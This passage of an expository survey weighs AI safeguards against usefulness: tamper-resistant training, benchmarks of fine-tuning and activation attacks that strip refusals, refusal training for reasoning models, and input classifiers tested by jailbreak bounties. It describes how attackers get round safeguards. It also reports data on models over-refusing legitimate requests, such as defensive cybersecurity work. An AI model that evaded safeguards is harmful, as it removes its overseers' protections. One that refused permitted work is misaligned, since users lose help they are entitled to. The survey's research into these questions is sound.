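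The developer can also choose a weaker setting. With λ<sub>TR</sub> at 1, the general score was 62.5% and the hazard score averaged 39.9% after the attacks. With λ<sub>TR</sub> at 4, the value used for the final biosecurity model, the scores were 54.7% and 35.2%. Raising λ<sub>TR</sub> from 1 to 4 lowered the hazard score by 4.7 points, but it also lowered the general score by 7.8 points.

Average scores overstate the protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Four of the 26 biosecurity attacks brought the hazard score back to about 60% or more, and the most successful reached 68%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%.

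In a preprint of the same title, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed that TAR could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but they reduced this to hundreds in the published version. Before publication, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that the result at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa's team confirmed this and found that a bug had made their original tests reuse orders from TAR's training.

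Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found still less resistance when they tested TAR on a slightly newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it with five step sizes. With the smallest, the hazard score was only 30.7% after 510 steps. With the other four, it exceeded 60% after 66 to 126 steps on average, compared with 23 to 40 for RMU. At those four step sizes, the attacker needed about three times as many steps against TAR as against RMU, which is a real improvement but a small one for someone who can let the training run longer.

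Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect a model's refusals instead of hiding knowledge. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations out of 10, the TAR model scored 6.3, which is 1.8 points below the 8.1 the same model scored without TAR. The researchers argued that benign capabilities were largely preserved because 6.3 is still better than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models.

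### What a legitimate user loses when fine-tuning

A protected model may also learn less from a user's own data. If *S* is a model's score on the new task before fine-tuning and *S′* its score afterwards, the loss in learning is

$$L_{\text{adapt}}=(S'_{\text{unprotected}}-S_{\text{unprotected}})-(S'_{\text{protected}}-S_{\text{protected}})$$

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts and tested them on high school economics. The biosecurity version improved from 59.7% to 64.7% and the chemical version from 58.6% to 62.8%, with little change in their hazard scores. This shows that a TAR model can still learn some economics. But the researchers did not fine-tune the unprotected model for comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have learned more. Part of the gain may also be relearned economics that TAR had removed.

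Economics is also an easy case because it is far from biology. For the biosecurity version, the simulated attackers fine-tuned the model on text that a language model had labelled as cellular biology and on a general synthetic biology collection. Much of this must have been ordinary science. A biology department that fine-tuned the model on its lecture notes would be doing nearly the same thing as the attackers, and TAR trains the model so that such fine-tuning fails.

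When TAR kept the hazard score low during an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low afterwards, so the failure can spread beyond biology. Tamirisa and colleagues don't count this against the defence, since they hold the attacker responsible for keeping the stolen model useful. But they warn that legitimate users would have to keep hazardous text out of their training data or end up with a poor model. It is unclear whether a hospital could safely train a model on its discharge letters, which often mention infections and cell counts.

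TAR may benefit users who fine-tune on truly unrelated data, because they are less likely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident than with an RMU model. When the researchers fine-tuned on harmless text from TAR's own retain set, the RMU model's biosecurity score returned to 60% or 68%, depending on the settings, while the TAR model's score stayed at 24%.

Harmful and useful fine-tuning are the same calculation on different examples, so a defence against one can block the other. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Self-destruction allows progress but is meant to ruin the model's general ability in the process. For example, a defence called CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed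 error token. If a toxicologist's fine-tuning data moved the weights in a similar direction, the toxicologist's model could break in the same way.

Rosati and colleagues studied a method that affects every kind of fine-tuning equally. A training step can't be too large where the loss curves sharply, or it overshoots. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and the fastest method of its class, the number of steps *k* that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

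$$k\ge\sqrt{\frac{2C\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

where *C* measures how sharply the loss can curve, θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting point and θ<sub>\*</sub> is the best set of weights for the new task. If *C* becomes 10,000 times as large, training takes about 100 times as many steps. Real language models have more complicated losses, but sharp curvature slows their training too.

Their method, SpecDef, raises *C* by scaling up parts of a few weight matrices and inserting extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. This took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model faces the same slowdown, whatever their data. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands such a defence can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. Because a skilled attacker could remove the defence,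 they see it as a way to prevent accidental misuse. An ordinary hospital that fine-tuned the model would be stuck with slow training.

Better measurements of this loss are possible. *Representation Noising* (2024) requires any defence to preserve "trainability", meaning that people can still train the model effectively on harmless data. It tests this on writing tasks that models do badly at first and much better after training, so that a failure to learn would be obvious. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence that blocks some training examples from changing the weights. It defines the safe pass rate as the share of harmless examples that the defence lets through. Like a classifier's false positive rate, this figure means little without the share of harmful examples blocked at the same threshold.

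### TamperBench: safety and usefulness together

Papers on tamper resistance have used different attacks and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safeguards, and interference with a model's activations while it runs.

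They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing it is. For usefulness, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, then kept the most harmful result among those that preserved at least 90% of the model's usefulness:

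$$SR_{\max}=\max_{a}\,SR(a(\theta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(a(\theta))\ge 0.9\,U(\theta)$$

Here *a* is an attack with particular settings, *SR* is the StrongREJECT score and *U* is the MMLU-Pro score. The condition matters because a badly damaged model can appear dangerous even if it would be little help to anyone. Without the condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

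Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The highest score for the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.88. Of the five defended versions of it that other researchers had published, TAR had the lowest worst-case score, 0.12 below the unprotected model's. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, only reduced the worst-case score to 0.87.

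TAR's advantage came with a large loss of capability. Before any tampering, its MMLU-Pro score was about 18%, compared with about 45% for both CRL and the unprotected model. With 560 questions, the margin of error on each score is about three or four points, so chance can't explain the gap. Part of the gap was a formatting problem, since 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't give the letter that the prompt asked for. When Hossain and colleagues had another model judge the content of the answers instead, the score rose to 24%. Both the formatting failures and the lost capability would affect a user who needs a program to read the model's answers.

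The harmfulness score doesn't reflect this loss of capability, because the 90% condition compares an attacked model with the defended model it started from. A defence that halved a model's usefulness before release could still score well on safety, so a reader needs both the harmfulness score and a measure of the defended model's capability.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful:

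| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| TAR | Average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the unprotected average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro on the two Llama models fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, while average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70 |

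An earlier workshop abstract, also called *TamperBench*, reported that a defence named Triplet was often the most robust and the best at preserving capability. The full paper doesn't repeat this claim.

The collapse of CTRL may have little to do with the defence itself. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same data mixture without CTRL's selection of examples, it did just as badly. T-Vaccine's developers judged usefulness by the model's performance after fine-tuning on a new task, so their test could have missed a collapse in the model as released. SpecDef would show the opposite pattern, scoring normally on release but learning poorly afterwards. A test of only one kind of loss could therefore make either defence look harmless.

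Better settings reduced some of the capability loss. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data were harmful. In five of six cases, the tuned defence removed less capability than the default one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the drop in MMLU-Pro score from applying Booster shrank from 14 points to 8. Tuned Booster also cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This protection could help a company that overlooks a few harmful examples in its own data, but no version withstood the strong attack.

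### The tamper resistance integral

TamperBench compares models before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also measure what happens in between, since a model that resists for 400 steps is safer than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate the tamper resistance integral,

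$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

where *t* is the number of steps so far and *T* is the total. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack. Multiplying the two quantities means that a model can't earn a high score by being safe and useless.

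TAR came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. That safety figure means TAR answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly. Random guessing on four-option questions would get 25% right, so TAR must often have failed to give a usable answer. Guessing would also have scored higher overall, at about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19.

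However, the integral doesn't isolate how much capability legitimate users lose. Most of its measurements come from a model under attack, which is when a self-destructing defence is supposed to ruin the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed count a ruined model as a failure, whereas Zloczower and colleagues count it as one way to defeat an attacker. A hospital would learn much more from the same test run during harmless fine-tuning.

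Small differences in the ranking also mean little. A version of Llama 3 defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations, scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, but changing the number of examples per training step moved the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defence against tampering, had the top score of 0.358.

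### Longer attacks and cheaper ones

Most defences are designed for an attacker who soon gives up. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of them on four models by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through 9,000 examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than on release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in some other runs the model became more harmful only with a loss of general capability.

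An attacker may be able to bypass safeguards without fine-tuning the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation, tested three open-weight models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. The attacks manipulated either the text given to the model or its activations while it ran, without changing the weights. They substantially increased harmful responses and required far fewer resources than fine-tuning. The paper recommends testing models against all of these attack routes before release and using several layers of safeguards.

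Training a model to resist tampering can make it easier to attack through prompts. Before any tampering, prompt-only attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time on the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 31.4% of the time on the version whose refusals Tamirisa and colleagues had protected with TAR. They did not treat resistance to these attacks as a priority, and suggested combining TAR with a safeguard designed for it.

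## Training models to refuse

The refusals that tamper-resistant training is meant to protect usually come from ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a refusal, and trains the model until it refuses similar requests. This training can harm legitimate users in two ways. It changes weights that also support other skills, so a model may get worse at mathematics while it learns to refuse questions about explosives. The model may also learn too broad a rule and refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

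### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes at length, before it answers. Developers can make one by training an existing chat model on worked solutions, but this tends to weaken its existing refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability a reasoning model loses when it is trained to refuse again.

They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models from the Qwen family separately on each of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model wrote a long chain of reasoning about each harmful question before answering it. The table gives percentages for one of the models, s1.1-32B. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and the last column is the share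 of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

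DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 31 points and left the model worse at these tests than the original chat model. SafeChain lowered the score by seven points and only halved the harmful answers. The first loss is too large to be due to chance. The second is less certain, because AIME has only 30 problems and the ten-point drop there is a difference of three problems. The 4.2-point drop on MATH-500 is just outside the unpaired margin of error of about 3.8 points.

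DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA scores of the other two models, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model, by about 15 points each. GPQA was the only reasoning test that Huang and colleagues reported for these models. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and didn't make it safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The DeepSeek model's score fell by only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written anyway, as text from one DeepSeek model would for another. But SafeChain also reduced the DeepSeek model's harmful answers relatively little, from 50.7% to 42.1%, so its score may have fallen less partly because it learned less from the safety training.

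### Why other studies found smaller losses

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned five small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its large model R1. To get safety examples in the same style, they gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse if it noticed an obvious risk, and kept 15,000 of the responses, including the reasoning. After fine-tuning on these examples, the average score on five general benchmarks barely changed for the two smallest models and rose by up to 2.4 points for the others.

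In that average, a gain on TruthfulQA offsets small losses elsewhere. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by three to eight points. On the other four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and programming, four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points on average. All five models got slightly worse at programming.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples. They started with about 41,000 harmful requests and had R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. GPT-4o then graded the results for safety, relevance and logic, and they selected 1,000 examples from those with full marks. Across five models, the share of safe answers rose by 40 points on average and the reasoning score fell by 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell by 3.0 points, while the largest model's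 rose by 1.3.

These teams used different models, tests and training settings, so their results don't isolate the effect of the examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 refusals and 100 answers to harmless questions, and varied the reasoning that came before each refusal. The table shows average scores on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

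| Reasoning before the refusal | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No safety training) | 58.4 | 47.2 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| Long, by R1, with the RealSafe instruction | 58.6 | 46.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Short, by GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Checklist of harms, by GPT-4o | 57.4 | 45.3 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| None | 58.4 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 |

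Leaving out the reasoning did the most damage, though the affected skills differed between models. The 32-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its programming score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B kept nearly all its mathematical ability but fell from 63.9% to 25.9% in programming. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have missed the loss. The 7-billion-parameter model lost no capability, but attacks on it succeeded 63.3% of the time both before and after training.

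GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and its brief notes are very different from R1's long deliberations. Yet training on them caused only modest losses, and none in the largest model. This suggests that the training text has to include some reasoning, whichever model wrote it. Text from a familiar source could still cause losses. When the team gave R1 a stricter instruction meant to remove hesitation from its reasoning, the Llama-based model trained on the resulting text lost 5.3 points, even though it had originally learned to reason from R1.

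### Safety examples in the model's own words

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of resemblance more directly by having each model write its own safety examples. The team added a sentence before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model usually reasoned its way to a refusal. It answered harmless prompts as usual. A separate safety model discarded unsafe answers, and the team fine-tuned the original model on the rest, without the added sentence.

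Their argument for this uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let *p* be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and let α be the probability that one of its answers passes the safety filter. Let *p*<sup>+</sup> be the same distribution restricted to answers that pass. If the training examples come from a distribution *r* that contains only passing answers, then

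$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the minimum change needed to make the model safe on that prompt. If half its answers already pass, this minimum is log 2, or about 0.69. The second term is the extra change from training on somebody else's answers, and it is zero only when the examples come from the model's own acceptable answers. Telling the model to refuse shifts its answers somewhat, so on harmful prompts the method reduces the extra change but may not remove it.

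Qwen3-4B's share of harmful answers on one test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Across the seven models tested, the change in reasoning score ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of 3.5. But when Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on examples written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always lower a model's reasoning score. Lee and colleagues measured familiarity using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means more familiar text. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on its own safety examples and 7.35 on the STAR-1 examples. The model's reasoning score was 64.9% before training, 65.0% after training on STAR-1, and 64.4% after training on its own examples. Resemblance to the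 model's own reasoning therefore can't fully explain how training affects the score, and the quality of the examples probably matters too.

Training settings also explain part of the disagreement. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005, ten times the rate for RealSafe-R1 and five times the rate for STAR-1. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues varied the rate on their 7-billion-parameter model, 0.000005 gave the best balance of reasoning and safety, and higher rates made both worse. Lee and colleagues also trained models on DirectRefusal, but used LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Their results ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9, compared with a 31-point loss in the original experiment. Their models were smaller, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the original loss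 was probably avoidable.

### Removing the conflict from each update

Better examples reduce the conflict between safety and other skills before training starts, while Sun and colleagues tried to remove it during training with a method called orthogonal gradient projection. The method resembles Disruption Masking in unlearning, but it works on directions across all the weights instead of one weight at a time.

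They begin with small sets of ordinary examples that represent the skills to protect. For each set *i*, they calculate the gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* of the model's loss. If training changes the weights θ by a small amount Δθ, the loss on that set becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)+\langle g_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The loss stays about the same if that product is zero, which means that the change is at right angles to *g<sub>i</sub>*. So the method removes from the safety gradient *g*<sub>safe</sub> any part that points along the protected directions:

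$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-\sum_{j}\langle g_{\text{safe}},u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

The vectors *u<sub>j</sub>* have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and span the same directions as the gradients *g<sub>i</sub>*. Training then follows the corrected gradient, which reduces the safety loss fastest among all the directions that leave the protected losses unchanged to this approximation. The protected directions shift as the weights change, so the team recalculated them every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

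The tests used two models and 10,000 safety examples. The models were first fine-tuned on safe answers, then trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Each cell in the table shows the score before safety training, after ordinary safety training, and after training with projection. The first two rows measure safety, and higher scores are better in every row.

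| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 56.6 → 99.9 → 94.5 | 44.8 → 95.5 → 97.1 |
| WildChat, harmful prompts | 15.8 → 59.4 → 45.8 | 16.0 → 65.8 → 63.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 → 43.3 → 57.7 | 64.3 → 51.9 → 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 → 0.3 → 3.3 | 3.3 → 0.5 → 3.0 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly worded text) | 46.3 → 34.5 → 43.7 | 77.6 → 66.9 → 72.4 |
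| MMLU | 71.1 → 69.0 → 70.0 | 73.5 → 72.1 → 70.6 |

For Qwen, projection recovered nearly all of the 12-point loss in following instructions, with little loss of safety. For Llama, it recovered a bit more than half of a 24-point loss, but about a third of the improvement on WildChat disappeared. On Qwen, however, MMLU scores fell further with projection than without it.

The average makes the method look better than these scores do. Sun and colleagues report that projection increased Llama's "average gain" from 19.7% to 33.0%. They calculate each gain relative to the model's original score, so small changes on SimpleQA, where Llama started at 1.9%, greatly affect the average. The recovery from 0.3% to 3.3% on that test adds about 16 points, more than the whole 13.3-point improvement. They do advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

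Projection also makes training slower. In the team's comparison, ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and projection took 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, much as the InstructGPT team had mixed in pretraining text, took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection protects mainly the skills that the developer thought to include. The model's SimpleQA score stayed low when the team used only a reference set about helpfulness, and recovered when they used one about truthfulness. A developer who wanted to keep a model useful to virologists would presumably need a reference set in virology, but the team did not test this.

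### Mixed effects across benchmarks

A single figure for how much safety training reduces capability can be misleading even when the changes are small. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tuned four models to make their refusals depend less on a small group of neurons. They report the percentage-point change on five benchmarks. WinoGrande and HellaSwag test common sense, and ARC-Challenge tests school science.

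| Model | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | +9.14 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.67 | +14.26 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.60 | +13.78 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.09 | +11.75 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 |

Every model's average across the five benchmarks improved, but without TruthfulQA, three of the four got slightly worse, while Llama-3-8B still gained a little. TruthfulQA scores also rose in all the RealSafe-R1 models, so safety training may well make models more careful about doubtful claims. That is a benefit, but it doesn't make up for lost knowledge that a user needs. The MMLU losses of 1.77 and 3.15 points exceed the margin of error for a test of that size, but Llama-3-8B's drop of 0.37 could easily be chance.

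### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Skill tests such as WinoGrande and HellaSwag are a poor guide to over-refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested an existing defence called Deep Refusal on Llama-3-8B. The defended model scored higher than the original on both tests, but it refused 48% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the original.

Those prompts came from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program. Safety training that barely affected reasoning could still make a model refuse many of them. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model refused 88.8% of the safe prompts, up from 8.4% before training. At 32 billion parameters, the rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call this a "slight increase", which is hard to accept for either model. The claim in their title, safety "without compromising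 reasoning capability", is roughly right, but intact reasoning doesn't help a person whose harmless question is refused.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 54.7% of XSTest's safe prompts when they trained it on refusals alone. The likely cause is that all 15,000 training prompts were harmful, so the training included no suspicious-looking questions that the model should answer. Adding 100 harmless examples reduced the refusal rate to between 6.7% and 12%, depending on the kind of reasoning used, but the share of successful attacks rose from at most 2% to between 4% and 7.3%. The added examples also came from XSTest, though they weren't the prompts used in the test, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of harmless request.

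Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests in STAR-1 into harmless ones with a similar structure, and added up to 915 of these to the training set. Averaged over two models, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models answered properly rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of harmful prompts handled safely fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning scores rose by about a point. The repair was only partial, since the models still failed to answer more than a fifth of the safe prompts properly.

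XSTest deliberately focuses on borderline wording, so its rates don't show how often someone would meet a mistaken refusal at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines real requests from 2,390 conversations collected at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The students were using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024.

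The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that avoided practical detail as refusals. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least, at 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% of those for malware analysis, and none of those for reading logs.

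The keywords don't fully explain the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and another to predict them from the presence of attack-related words and claims of authorisation. Given one refused request and one answered request, the first classifier would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time. The second would do so only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the models apparently refused requests that were close in overall meaning to an attack, as much defensive work is.

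Students who said they had permission were refused more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% for the rest. Some of that gap may arise because students explained themselves more often when they were asking for something sensitive. The researchers therefore rewrote the refused requests without the claim of permission, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the claim itself caused refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them.

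A model has some reason to ignore a claim of permission, since anyone can type one, but little reason to treat an honest claim as a warning sign. The effect was strongest when a request contained both a claim of permission and attack-related words, and the models refused half of those requests. The published rates imply that this figure rests on only about ten conversations, so it is tentative. Campbell and colleagues call the requests with and without attack-related words semantically equivalent, but the two groups involved different tasks, so the words alone may not have tripled the risk of refusal.

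Some refusals in security are deliberate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it let defenders use the model for code review and patching but had it refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for defenders in the following weeks. Adding harmless examples to the training data wouldn't help someone who needs such an exploit, because OpenAI intended the refusal.

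### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one worded a little more suspiciously, although the risk was the same.

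OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5, judges the content of the answer. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers something else. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer *i* gets a safety score *s<sub>i</sub>* and a helpfulness score *h<sub>i</sub>*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

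$$r_i=h_i\,s_i$$

Suppose a detailed answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general answer with references to safety standards might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the training favours the general answer. A reward for refusing correctly would give the curt refusal full marks, so the model would have no incentive to offer more.

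To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, and had another model grade the answers. The version trained with the new method gave safe answers to dual-use prompts more often. Its answers were also more helpful overall, and its unsafe answers were less severe. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The team saw similar patterns when it compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways.

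The helpfulness result is limited for specialists because Yuan and colleagues measured only answers that the grader had marked as safe. This excluded detailed answers marked as unsafe, however useful they would have been to a legitimate user. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and suggested asking the manufacturer, so a licensed display engineer would get less from it than from o3, which gave a complete answer. Part of the safety gain on dual-use prompts comes from answers like GPT-5's. These general answers are still a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise have been refused outright.

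Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a method that makes refusals more constructive without changing the model's decision to refuse. As partial answers become more common, counting refusals will leave out more of what users lose.

Such a count would also miss a gap that OpenAI reported in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items framed as safety research and about 16% of those framed as capabilities research. OpenAI did not find the cause, so the gap can't be attributed to refusal training or any other safeguard.

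## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

People can often talk a model out of a refusal. In its 2025 study *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attack prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% of them worked. A classifier adds a check that doesn't depend on the model's own training. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so people whose requests never trigger it keep the full model, with only slightly more delay and computation. Legitimate users lose capability when their requests resemble the ones the classifier should block, and how much they lose depends largely on how strict the developer makes it.

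### From a written list to a filter

Anthropic starts with a plain-language document, called a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A Claude model then helps write many requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic translates these examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known attacks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject however someone words it. Finally, it trains the classifier on the labelled examples and, to reduce false alarms, on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor.

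A developer can change what such a classifier blocks by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. This takes weeks, whereas changing a pretraining filter means training the whole model again. But the examples cover only what somebody thought to put on the list. If the list doesn't mention patients asking about lab results, the training data may contain no such questions marked as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2026 study improved on the first system, suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

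A trained classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. Suppose the score can be converted into a probability *p* that the request is harmful. Let *H* be the cost of answering a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

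If answering one harmful request is as bad as blocking 999 harmless ones, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold will be harmless. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

Fallback to a weaker model lowers the best threshold, because a user who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets none, which makes *B* smaller. If fallback cuts the loss from a wrong block to a tenth, the threshold in the example drops to about 0.01%. Each wrong block then does less harm, but the developer has a reason to accept more of them.

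### The first version

Anthropic tested its classifier prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to go into a product.

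A revised version cut the success rate of the 10,000 attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

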